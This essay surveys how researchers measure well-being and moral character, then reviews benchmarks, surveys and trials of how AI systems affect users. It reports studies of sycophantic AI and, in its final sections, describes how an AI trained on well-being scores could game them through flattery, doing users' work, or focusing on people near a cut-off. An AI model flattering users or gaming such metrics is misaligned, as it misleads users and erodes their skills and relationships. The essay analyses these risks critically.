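Friends, relatives and colleagues can supply informant reports, which researchers have studied most thoroughly for subjective well-being. Across 44 independent samples with 8,897 participants, people's ratings of their own well-being correlated at .42 on average with ratings from people who knew them. Agreement was higher for life satisfaction and happiness than for pleasant feelings, and lowest for unpleasant feelings, which may be easier to hide. It was also higher for older people and when researchers used several informants or several questions.

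A correlation of .42 means that the two ratings share about 18% of their variation. The overlap is small partly because both ratings contain a lot of error. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) estimates from 335 families that self-ratings and informant ratings are equally valid, and that only about a third of the variation in any single rating reflects actual well-being. If the errors are unrelated, two such ratings should correlate at about .33 (√⅓ × √⅓). So an average of .42 gives no reason to think people are badly wrong about how satisfied they are.

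Informants should have more to add about conduct, because colleagues can see whether someone covers a shift and have less at stake than the person being rated. But informants are not neutral, because people usually choose ones who like them. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that the ideal informant would know a person well without particularly liking them. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, which combines 152 samples totaling 33,033 people, found that self-ratings and informant ratings of five broad personality traits differed by less than 0.04 standard deviations on average. Either people do not generally flatter themselves on these traits, or their informants flatter them about as much.

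Reputation carries some information about character. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, informants agreed to some extent with one another, and with the people they rated, about six moral traits. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* links honesty and proneness to guilt, whether rated by people themselves or by their peers, with less delinquency and less misconduct at work.

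However, Pringle, Sun and Carlson's *What is the moral person like?* found among 458 people that impressions of someone's morality mostly reflect the individual judge's own view and are coloured by a general tendency to see the person positively. Where people and their informants agreed, their judgements were more informative. According to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*, participants who saw themselves as moral, and whose informants agreed, behaved more generously in a public goods game, in which players choose how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared pot.

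Few researchers have compared eudaimonic scores with what other people observe. Vescovelli, Albieri and Ruini (2014), in *Self-rated and observer-rated measures of well-being and distress in adolescence*, gave Ryff's scales to 150 Italian high-school students and asked their teachers to rate the students' behaviour and emotional difficulties. The students' scores correlated with everything the teachers rated except emotional symptoms. This is encouraging for Ryff's scales, because the teachers were not relying on the students' view of themselves. But teachers may rate a confident, likeable student's behaviour as better than it is.

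### Are people with a good reputation happier?

Informant reports also let researchers study whether good people are happier without asking them how good they are. Sun, Wu and Goodwin (2025), in *Are moral people happier?*, did this in three studies. They defined moral character by widely accepted virtues such as compassion, honesty and fairness, and participants rated only their own well-being.

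In the first study, people close to American undergraduates rated the students' character, in samples of 221 and 286. In the second, 711 Chinese employees rated their coworkers. In the third, the researchers sought people at the extremes by asking Americans to name the most moral, least moral and morally average people they knew. They then recruited 281 of those named, who reported their own well-being and suggested further informants.

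People with better moral reputations generally reported more happiness and more meaning in life. The pattern mostly held when the researchers controlled for religiosity, other background characteristics and how much the informants liked the person. It was about equally strong for kindness and integrity. In Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others?*, Sun adds that the link with happiness appeared in only one of the two undergraduate samples, while the link with meaning was more consistent. In Pringle and colleagues' study, however, the people whom both sides saw as moral were not clearly better off.

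On this evidence, a contented fraudster such as Victor is possible but probably less typical than a contented honest person. If the correlation between moral character and happiness were .2, about 56 of every 100 people in the happier half of the population would be in the more moral half, and 44 in the less moral half. An employer or a government could not use happiness scores to tell who was in the more moral half.

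Victor is also a problem for the method. His friends admire him, so a study like Sun's would probably count him as a happy man of good character, which would strengthen the correlation. Wrongdoers get low ratings only if others have noticed what they did, and those people may be unhappy because they have lost friends or jobs. Sun suggests that moral people may be happier partly because others like and respect them more. If so, some of the benefit comes from being thought good, and a successful fraudster would get that benefit too.

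Sun says the studies cannot show whether becoming more moral would make anyone happier. Unhappiness might instead make people too preoccupied to care much about others.

### Watching what people do

In *Beyond Self-Report in the Study of Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-Being*, Nave, Sherman and Funder (2008) compared well-being scores with acquaintances' reports, clinicians' judgments and filmed social behaviour. They found further evidence that hedonic and eudaimonic well-being overlap. This suggests that the overlap is not just a result of how people answer questionnaires, although Goodman and colleagues later proposed that behaviour might separate the two. The World Database of Happiness left the study out of its archive of findings on the ground that it used no valid measure of happiness. Filmed social behaviour can show whether someone is warm or at ease, but seldom whether they keep their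 promises.

Audio recordings cover more of ordinary life. Participants carry a device that might record 30 seconds every ten minutes for a week or two, which is 5% of the time, or 48 minutes of a 16-hour day. Coders then listen for acts such as offering help, showing sympathy or being condescending. Sun and Schwitzgebel report that even with three or four coders per person, agreement is often only modest. The recordings capture compassion much better than honesty, because a lie usually sounds like any other remark.

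Other researchers use laboratory games, records of charitable giving, or arrests and convictions. These measures leave less room for interpretation, but they rarely reveal motives. For example, participants who keep a bonus payment they could have donated may look selfish when they need the money. When researchers asked online workers why they kept such a bonus, 47% gave financial need as their main reason. Someone may also donate a large sum in order to be admired.

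The acts that reveal most about character are hard to observe. A researcher can easily give people a chance to lie about a coin flip for money, but what they do may be weak evidence of how they treat their families. Few people ever get the chance to save a life, and people who cheat on their spouses or their taxes try to hide it.

Because each method misses something different, researchers can use one to check another. Fowers and others did this with a fairness questionnaire in 2022. People who scored high on it were less easily swayed by circumstances that can lead people to act unfairly. Such a result supports a questionnaire better than another correlation with happiness does, because it links the answers to conduct that was not self-reported.

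### A science of virtue

Fowers wants researchers to combine such methods systematically. In *Virtue Theory*, Fowers, Cokelet and Leonhardt (2024) complain that research on the virtues consists of separate studies with no shared theory. They propose that moral virtues are acquired traits that show in behaviour, follow from knowledge and are rightly motivated. They therefore want studies to cover four components of each virtue: behaviour, cognition, emotion and motivation, and practical wisdom.

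Some researchers, like Aristotle, count behaviour as virtuous action only when the right understanding, feeling and motive accompany it, so no single method can measure a virtue. To study fairness in managers, a researcher might look at how they share out unpopular shifts, test whether they can spot an unfair rota, ask them to explain their choices, and ask staff how their managers handle hard cases.

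Fowers and colleagues study the ordinary virtues of decent people rather than those of saints and sages. They also turn philosophers' claims into testable hypotheses, such as that people show a virtue consistently, that they can cultivate it, and that it contributes to a good life. Where philosophers disagree about a virtue, researchers can compare the effects of each understanding, for example by testing whether a libertarian or a liberal understanding of justice does more for cooperation in groups.

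Testing whether virtue contributes to a good life requires measuring both virtue and the good life. Fowers thinks the measure of a good life has to cover choiceworthy goods, such as friendship and justice, and not just satisfaction. A researcher could measure a friendship by questioning both friends, and justice in a workplace by comparing how it treats people who do the same work. These measures would have to be separate from the measures of virtue. If kindness counted towards both scores, they would correlate even if being kind did nothing else for a person's life.

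One objection to this programme is that stable virtues may not exist. Some philosophers and psychologists argue that conduct depends much more on the situation than on character. Fowers and colleagues answer that a virtue requires consistency but not constancy. A generous person gives on many occasions but not to someone who is exploiting them, and even good people act badly when they are tired or distracted. This reply is reasonable, but it allows a sympathetic researcher to explain away any failure to give by deciding that the situation did not call for generosity. To avoid this, researchers have to specify in advance which situations call for generosity, and then observe the same people in several of them. Fowers and colleagues note that most studies of virtue have surveyed people only once.

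Each informant also sees only part of a person's life. A manager may be patient at work and cruel at home. Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend using several informants from different parts of the person's life, such as a friend, a partner and a coworker. This would identify many people who behave well only in front of some audiences, but not someone whose whole circle shares their faults. Sun and Schwitzgebel give the example of a Nazi whose informants are other Nazis.

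That example raises the question of who decides what counts as virtue. People agree on this more than one might expect. When students at two American universities rated how relevant various traits were to morality, the average ratings correlated at .98. But political liberals and conservatives weigh loyalty and equality differently, and large majorities have been wrong, as they were about slavery. Even people who agree on a list of virtues may disagree about whether a stingy but fair person is better than a generous one who has favourites.

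Sun and Schwitzgebel conclude that nobody is likely to build an accurate measure of overall moral goodness. They think rough comparisons are still possible, since Stalin was clearly worse than Martin Luther King, and that researchers can do better by narrowing their claims. To find out whether its nurses are honest about mistakes, a hospital needs a clear standard of honesty and a way to compare the nurses' reports with what happened on the ward, but not a complete theory of virtue. This comparison would provide evidence of excellent activity, though it would cover only one part of flourishing.

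Covering a whole life is the hardest requirement to meet. McLoughlin and colleagues followed people for two months, and audio recordings usually cover a week or two. Financial and criminal records can span decades, but they include few of a person's acts and almost none of the reasons for them, and closer observation would invade people's privacy. To cover a whole life, a researcher would have to combine old records with the memories of people who knew someone at different ages. Biographers do roughly this, but it would be far too slow for a survey of thousands of people.

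## Testing what AI systems do to people's flourishing

Following people over a whole life is too slow to show what AI systems are doing to their users now, so researchers use quicker methods. Some grade a model's answers. Others ask users how their lives are going, or run randomized trials, which assign people by chance to different AI systems or to none. Trials are the best way to show that an AI system caused a change, but most so far have measured changes in what people report about themselves, so the doubts about self-report apply to them too.

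### Benchmarks that grade a model's answers

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The technology company Gloo directed the work, with help from the firm Valkyrie Intelligence and the Bible publisher Biblica. The questions cover VanderWeele's six areas and a seventh, faith and spirituality, which his index leaves out.

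More than two thirds of the questions have a correct answer. The rest ask for advice on realistic situations, and the model replies in its own words.

| Area | Source of the questions with correct answers | Average score of 28 models (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Short moral scenarios from a standard AI test | 58 |
| Relationships | Sociology questions and a practice exam for family therapists | 67 |
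| Happiness | Questions that a language model wrote from a paper by VanderWeele | 65 |
| Meaning | Academic philosophy questions | 56 |
| Health | Anatomy, medicine and nutrition questions | 72 |
| Finances | Personal finance quizzes | 81 |
| Faith | Questions about world religions | 35 |

A model can therefore gain points for supporting people's health by correctly answering questions about anatomy, and for supporting meaning by correctly answering questions about what philosophers have written. Such knowledge may improve its advice, but it isn't enough to make the advice good.

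Other language models act as judges, each told to be an expert in one area. They grade the advice by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is actionable. Judges for other areas also grade an answer if they rate it as relevant. If someone asks how to invest retirement savings and the model suggests talking it over with the family, the relationships judge also scores that suggestion. Each area gets three scores: one for correct answers, one for advice on its own questions, and one for relevant advice in answers to other areas' questions.

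Hilliard and colleagues combine the scores with a geometric mean, so that a model cannot easily hide a weak area behind strong ones:

1. For each area, multiply the three scores and take the cube root.
2. Multiply the seven area scores and take the seventh root.

Suppose a model scores 90 in six areas and 30 in the seventh. Its geometric mean is about 77, while its ordinary average is about 81. If the seventh score were 0, the geometric mean would also be 0.

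The penalty is small unless one score is very low. The best of the 28 models, OpenAI's o3, scored between 43 (faith) and 88 (finances). Its overall score was 72, and an ordinary average would have been 73. Leaving out faith would have raised its score to 78. For this model, the choice of areas mattered much more than the formula, as it did when the Global Flourishing Study compared countries with and without the questions about money.

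GPT-4o mini, one of the smaller models, chose the correct answer to only 6% of the moral scenarios, but the judges gave it 85 out of 100 for its advice on character. Random guessing among the four possible answers would get about 25% right, so the 6% probably means that the model had trouble with the format, and is weak evidence about its moral judgment. The low score still pulled its character score, the geometric mean of 6, 85 and 82, down to 34. GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges, and Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that a model might favour answers from its own family.

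Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, simulate whole conversations instead of asking single questions. The team, based mainly at the MIT Media Lab, turned 26 existing benchmarks into 809 metrics, each describing one kind of behaviour that might help or harm a user. A language model plays a teenager or an adult for six turns of conversation with the model under test, and another language model judges whether the behaviour occurred. The researchers tested ten models, running six conversations per metric with each model, for a total of 48,540.

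The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. In another version of the paper, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the models did worst on learning and skill development, where they showed the helpful behaviours in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 16.3%. One helpful behaviour in this area is guiding a student's reasoning until they can solve a problem themselves. Doing the work for the student without any teaching counts as harmful.

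The researchers designed the simulated users to put pressure on the model, so the 16.3% does not mean that five in six real conversations about schoolwork damage someone's learning. It does suggest that most models give in when a user pushes them to do the work. Whether that is bad also depends on the user, since a retired man who wants a letter to the council by noon may not want to become a better writer.

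The automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the conversations they reviewed, with a reported kappa of 0.667, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, this result is two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That is decent for a subject on which people disagree, and many benchmarks have less evidence behind them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% of the papers included any statistical testing of the benchmark's properties.

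Neither benchmark measures what happens to a person. A model gets full credit for patiently explaining a proof, even if most pupils would skip to the last line and copy it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that researchers will eventually have to link the models' behaviour to human outcomes. Until they do, a high score shows only that a model behaves as experts think a helpful system should.

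### Asking users how they are doing

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports a study of people who use Claude, the company's chatbot. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of how they had used Claude. The survey covered life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Just under 70% of users said that life was going well or very well, about the same share as in the general public.

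People's well-being was almost unrelated to how much time they spent with Claude, and more closely related to how deliberately they used AI. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), explains that Anthropic measured "intentionality", meaning how far people use AI on purpose and feel in control of it. People with higher intentionality scored higher on all four measures, and the strongest correlation was with self-knowledge (.36).

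People whose lives are in order may find it easier to use anything deliberately, whether a chatbot or a credit card, so a link between deliberate AI use and doing better doesn't show that deliberate use helps. Intentionality and self-knowledge are also similar things to say about oneself, so people who like to think of themselves as self-aware and disciplined will tend to score high on both.

Between March and September, capability was the only one of the four scores to fall by a statistically significant amount, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among users aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, three times the average. A quarter of them told interviewers that one of their skills had declined, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. The skills they mentioned included programming, writing, close reading and thinking independently.

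凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), on the Chinese portal Ifeng, reports that usage records showed no link between how much people used Claude and the drop in how capable they felt, and that people whose use increased felt slightly more capable. The study had no comparison group of people without AI. Young adults may have felt less capable in September because they had just started a job or failed to find one. Fewer than a third of the original respondents took part in both surveys, and those who stayed may differ from those who left.

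Even a rise in how capable people feel would be hard to interpret. About 80% of the people Anthropic interviewed about their skills said they had improved a skill or learned a new one, but Huxiu reports that 69% of the new skills involved relying on AI. A shopkeeper who can now build a website with Claude's help can do something new, as long as Claude is available. This case fits Aristotle's remark that someone can produce a grammatical sentence at another's prompting without being a grammarian.

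Anthropic also had a stake in the results, since it was studying its own product. It used Claude to rate how positive people were about AI in their interviews, and Claude rated 80% of them as positive. But the company published the unwelcome finding about capability, which is some reason to trust the rest.

*State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (MIT Media Lab, 2026) surveyed 1,025 Americans using VanderWeele's questions. 79% of respondents said that AI had a positive overall influence on their life, and only about 4% said it had a negative one. These figures show that most people are pleased with AI, but they are much weaker evidence about its effects, because respondents can't observe the life they would have had without it. For example, a man who now asks AI for advice on repairs instead of ringing his brother may count the quick answers as a benefit and not notice that he and his brother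 talk less.

### Feeling close to an AI companion

If people can feel competent without becoming more skilled, they may also feel connected without having better relationships. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) examined feelings of connection and the quality of relationships separately. They reanalysed a survey of 467 adults in Britain and the United States who talk to AI for social purposes, three quarters of them with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT.

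Sahandi and Banks sorted the users into five groups by how enriching they found the conversations, how in tune with the AI they felt, how useful it was to them, how much they thought it could feel, and how much it seemed part of themselves. They compared the groups on relatedness, using items adapted from Chen and colleagues' need satisfaction scale, and on loneliness over the past two weeks. Both scores run from 1 to 7.

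| Group | Share of users | Felt relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |

Relatedness rises steadily with closeness to the AI. The groups account for 34% of the variation in relatedness (equivalent to a correlation of about .58) but only 4% of the variation in loneliness (a correlation of .2). Users in the disengaged group felt far less relatedness than those in the intimate-casual group, yet the two groups were equally lonely. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI can meet immediate relational needs without necessarily resolving a wider disconnection from other people.

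Their conclusion is plausible, but the wording of the questions may explain much of the gap. The relatedness items were about how far talking with the AI affected feelings such as closeness to others, while the loneliness items were about life in general. The researchers also grouped people partly by how close they felt to the AI. People who feel close to an AI are almost certain to say it helps them feel close and cared for, so the 34% partly reflects asking a similar question twice.

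The results don't show that AI companions make people lonely either. The most attached users were the least lonely, though there were only about 30 of them. Perhaps the AI helped them, or perhaps people with good friends also find it easy to get on with a chatbot. Everyone answered only once, so the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

In the survey, closeness also did not depend on believing that the AI has feelings. Even the most attached group scored 3.94 on that question, just below the midpoint. A friend in Aristotle's sense wishes the other person well, but many of these users felt close to something that, as far as they could tell, might not be able to do so. A high relatedness score is therefore not evidence of that kind of friendship.

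*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those still using them intensively a year later reported lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which explained most of the link.

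The links were weak. More intensive use went with slightly less time in company (−.17), and time in company went with slightly higher well-being (about .15). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of roughly −.02. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time in company and final well-being in the same survey. They allowed for how people had been doing a year earlier, but a woman who lost her closest friend during that year might have turned to the chatbot because she was lonely. Engagement at the start of the year had no direct link with well-being at the end.

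### Trials that add an AI system

A randomized trial helps separate an AI system's effects from those of bereavement, as in the case of the woman who lost her friend. If chance decides which system each person gets, bereaved people should be about equally common in every group, so a difference that appears afterwards probably comes from the system.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the first large trials, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers varied the model's personality, whether people typed or spoke, and the kind of conversation. They asked about loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is only a correlation. Everyone used ChatGPT, so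 the trial also could not compare using it with going without. OpenAI added an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, combined with user surveys, which shows how people use the product but is also correlational.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the AI's behaviour more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal model to one that joked, talked about itself and acted as if it wanted a friendship. They randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics.

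In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the friendlier versions less engaging and the colder ones more so. People did not find the friendlier versions more helpful. Yet averaged over the month, users of the friendlier versions felt 6 points sadder at the thought of ending the conversations than users of the colder ones, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future.

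Kirk and colleagues compare this with findings on addiction, where people can keep wanting something they like less and less. Overall, 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more will show it.

After a month, the friendly versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04, too small to distinguish from chance). People felt slightly better immediately after talking to them, but this effect faded over the month. Participants who discussed personal matters ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Asking participants after each chat whether they had enjoyed it would have given a much more favourable result than measuring their health at the end.

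This does not settle whether AI companions are good for people. The volunteers came from the general population, and many did not particularly need company. An isolated person might benefit more, or become more dependent. The health measures were also questionnaires, which covered anxiety, depression, loneliness and similar matters, but not excellent activity.

Developers who set out to improve well-being have had somewhat better results. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app with a chatbot called Sunnie that suggests activities such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. They gave it to about half of 486 American students for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more pleasant feelings than those without it. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations, which puts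 the average student with the app above about 63% of those without it.

The students with the app also became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging. Their scores on a flourishing questionnaire stayed steady, while the other students' scores fell slightly. Depression, anxiety, stress and unpleasant feelings did not change. Most of the positive results only just reached statistical significance. For loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, the probability of a result at least this strong arising by chance was between 3% and 5%. With so many outcomes tested, one or two of these results may be due to chance.

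The waiting list is a bigger weakness, because students knew whether they were getting something meant to help. Those with the app might have improved as much with a paper diary and a weekly reminder. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. None of this makes the findings wrong, but an independent trial comparing the app with another activity would be more convincing.

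The Flourish trial improves on earlier work by following students through six weeks of an ordinary term. Cachia and colleagues cite one earlier finding that structured chatbot dialogues can bring short-term gains in well-being, but researchers measured those gains in a laboratory and at a single point in time.

Sunnie's design is closer to Aristotle's idea of flourishing than its outcome measures are. The app encourages students to do things, many of which involve other people. But the reported outcomes don't include whether students gave more compliments or whether their friends noticed.

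### A trial that took AI away

So many people now use AI that researchers struggle to find anyone who has never tried it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, instead studied people who already used it. Between May and July 2026, they paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for one day or two weeks. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked for lapses.

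Most participants used ChatGPT for work and practical questions, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected related to relationships or personal reflection. Even so, the people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also reported more in-person contact (0.18) and more social support (0.10), and they did not spend significantly more or less time working. Some described asking relatives for recipes or talking through ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI.

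These effects are small. A difference of 0.10 would put the average person in the two-week group at about the 54th percentile of the one-day group. Participants' mood and overall psychological well-being did not change. But the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial (0.16), when people were free to use AI again. It was larger among those who had used ChatGPT for longer but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it, which agrees with Anthropic's finding about time spent with Claude.

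Zhao and colleagues also used Chen and colleagues' questionnaire on the three basic needs. At the end of the two weeks, they found no clear change in competence or autonomy. Two weeks later, people who had given up AI for longer scored higher on both, by 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that such effects take time to develop. The higher scores may also reflect pride in having managed two weeks without AI. Because the questionnaire measures how capable people feel, the higher competence scores do not show that their abilities improved.

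The participants had agreed to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, so the trial excluded people who could not face doing without it. They also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have reported being more sociable because they expected to be. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Still, the trial provides better evidence than the surveys do that everyday AI use can replace contact between people, because participants were assigned to groups at random.

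It is also one of the few studies that measured conduct as well as feelings. Talking to a neighbour instead of a chatbot is an action, though it is too early to say whether the person did it well. Participants reported these contacts themselves, but mostly in short daily surveys, which rely less on memory.

### When people feel helped but do worse

Questionnaires are hardest to use when people are pleased with an AI system that makes them act worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, describes experiments on AI that flatters its users. Participants read or took part in conversations about a conflict with another person, and the AI took the user's side for some participants but not for others.

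People who got the flattering version were 28% less willing to repair the conflict when it was hypothetical and 10% less willing when they chatted with the AI live. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again. The flattering answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may be why people were less willing to make up.

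Suppose Greta has quarrelled with her sister over their mother's care. A flattering chatbot tells her that she has done more than her share and has every right to be angry. She feels understood, closes the app in a better mood and does not ring her sister. If a researcher asked her that evening about her autonomy, self-acceptance and satisfaction with the AI, she might score higher on all three. On Aristotle's view she has become slightly worse off, because she has failed to treat her sister as a good person would.

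The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, and some of them may have apologised later. The gap between 28% and 10% also suggests that the effect is smaller in a live conversation than on paper. But the outcome is unusually relevant to flourishing because it concerns how people treat others. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, whose 2026 study Zhao and colleagues cite, found that flattering AI makes human interaction feel harder and less satisfying over time. If that happens to Greta, she may also find her sister harder to talk to when she does ring.

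Something similar happens outside experiments. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyzes 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI was undermining people's own judgment about what to believe, value or do. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that the vast majority of personal conversations were productive, but that affected users initially gave their conversations positive ratings. Ratings given at the end of a chat are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

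Researchers can test skill more easily than judgment, because they can set an exam. In a trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints like a tutor, or only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutor version raised them by 127%. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had used only books and notes, while those who had used the tutor version did about as well.

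Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better in the exam, which they had not. A competence questionnaire would therefore have missed the harm from the chatbot and shown a benefit from the tutor that did not exist. The results also give some support to the preference in ImpactBench for guiding a student's reasoning, since the tutor avoided most of the harm, though it did not leave students better at mathematics than their books had.

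The exam let Bastani and colleagues judge students' performance without relying on the students' own opinions. There is no equivalent exam for friendship or fairness, but other people could provide some of the evidence. In a trial of flattering AI, researchers could ask Greta's sister a month later whether she and Greta were speaking.

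## Choosing what an AI should track and for what purpose

Asking Greta's sister whether the two are speaking would be a good way to measure the outcome of a trial of flattering AI, but the answer shouldn't be used to train the AI. If a company rewarded its chatbot whenever a user's sister said yes, the chatbot might write warm messages in Greta's name. The sister would then say yes to a researcher too, although Greta had done nothing. Her answer is good evidence only while nobody is training the AI to produce it, so we can't judge a measure without knowing how people will use it.

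### Four uses of a measure

Developers, researchers and users could use a well-being measure in four ways:

1. As an optimization target. Developers reward the AI during training for whatever raises users' scores.
2. As an outcome in an independent trial. Researchers outside the company assign people to different systems by chance and compare their scores afterwards.
3. As a warning sign. Someone looks into falling scores, but nobody takes a high score as proof that all is well.
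4. As a prompt for reflection. Users choose the questions, see their own answers and decide what to do about them, if anything.

These uses place different demands on a measure. A trial can tolerate many errors about individuals, because random assignment spreads them about equally across the groups. Reflection requires hardly any accuracy. A man who notices that he has given "seeking to develop the best in oneself" a 2 for three months running may learn something, even if his 2 means the same as his neighbour's 4. Using the score as a target for an AI is the most demanding use, because the score must continue to reflect the good it stands for even in situations that the AI itself brings about.

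Warning signs produce many false alarms. Suppose an app has 10,000 users and is harming 200 of them, and the company flags anyone whose need frustration rises sharply within a month. The company flags 140 of the 200. It also flags 980 of the other 9,800 because of troubles unrelated to the app, such as losing a job or quarreling with a partner. The app is therefore harming one in eight of the 1,120 people flagged. A flag is a good enough reason to ask someone how they are, but not to conclude that the app has harmed them.

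Using a well-being score for one purpose can also make it less useful for another. If developers train an AI to raise the score, it may stay high when something goes wrong, so it no longer works as a warning. For the same reason, a trial that uses that score will make the product look better than it is.

### Why a proxy gets worse under pressure

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: when people turn a measure into a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. Mood and excellent activity may go together in ordinary life, which makes mood a fair proxy. But anyone who tries hard to improve mood will find ways to do it that have nothing to do with such activity.

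For example, a company might compare two policies for its chatbot by adding up two equally weighted scores. One measures users' mood, and the other measures their activity, meaning how much they do and how well.

| Policy | Change in mood | Change in activity | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are doing wonderfully | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| Encourage users to do what they have been putting off | 0 | +2 | +2 |

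A company that goes by the score will choose the first policy, and its users will do less, or do it worse, than if it had left the chatbot unchanged. The company measured mood and activity perfectly, and its only mistake was letting gains in mood make up for losses in activity.

The company could count activity three times as heavily as mood. The first policy would then score 1 (4 − 3) and the second 6. But a third policy that raises mood by 10 points and lowers activity by 1 would score 7 and rank first. Training in effect searches through many policies, so it is likely to find one like this. A better rule would reject any policy that lowers activity, whatever it does for mood. This works only if the company measures activity accurately. If it relies on users' own reports, a chatbot that congratulates people on everything they do might raise reported activity too.

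Mood also changes much faster. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on training language models for well-being, explain that the outcomes people care about arrive late and are hard to trace to any one reply, so training drifts towards plentiful, immediate signals. In their example, someone keeps asking an AI about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is harmless as a single answer. After weeks of hearing it, the user may still not have faced the obvious, yet no rating of a single reply would have counted against the AI.

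Anderson and colleagues suggest three better kinds of signal. The easiest to implement is to score each reply for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting users to consider someone else's point of view. A harder one is to train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest is to compare whole conversations by whether people later report less regret or more clarity. This last signal comes closest to what matters, but a persuasive AI could also lower regret by convincing people that their bad decisions were good.

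Having a validated questionnaire for a long-term outcome isn't enough to make that outcome a useful optimization target. Psychologists validate a scale by studying people whose scores nobody is trying to raise, so the results are weak evidence of how well it will work once an AI is trying to raise them.

### How an AI could raise each score

Flattery would raise scores on several instruments. An AI could raise a neglectful father's score on Ryff's self-acceptance scale by assuring him that he did his best. People who hear every day that they are kind may rate themselves higher on Diener's "I am a good person and live a good life" and on VanderWeele's item about always promoting good. Praise for someone's half-formed opinions could lead them to report more confidence on the Riverside scale that they know what is important.

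Scores for mastery and competence would rise if the AI did people's work for them. A woman whose AI pays her bills, answers her emails and books her appointments may well feel in charge of her life, but she would not find out how much of it she could manage alone unless the service went down for a week. An AI that writes someone's novel could also raise their accomplishment score on the PERMA-Profiler. This need not be bad for people who hate paperwork, but their scores would no longer be evidence of what they can do.

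An AI could also supply a feeling of companionship, which would raise relatedness on Chen and colleagues' scale. It could raise answers to VanderWeele's two relationship questions just by lowering people's expectations. If a company used the Mental Health Continuum to count how many users are flourishing, the AI could concentrate on people just below Keyes's cut-off for flourishing and ignore those who are languishing, since a small improvement would move only the first group into that category.

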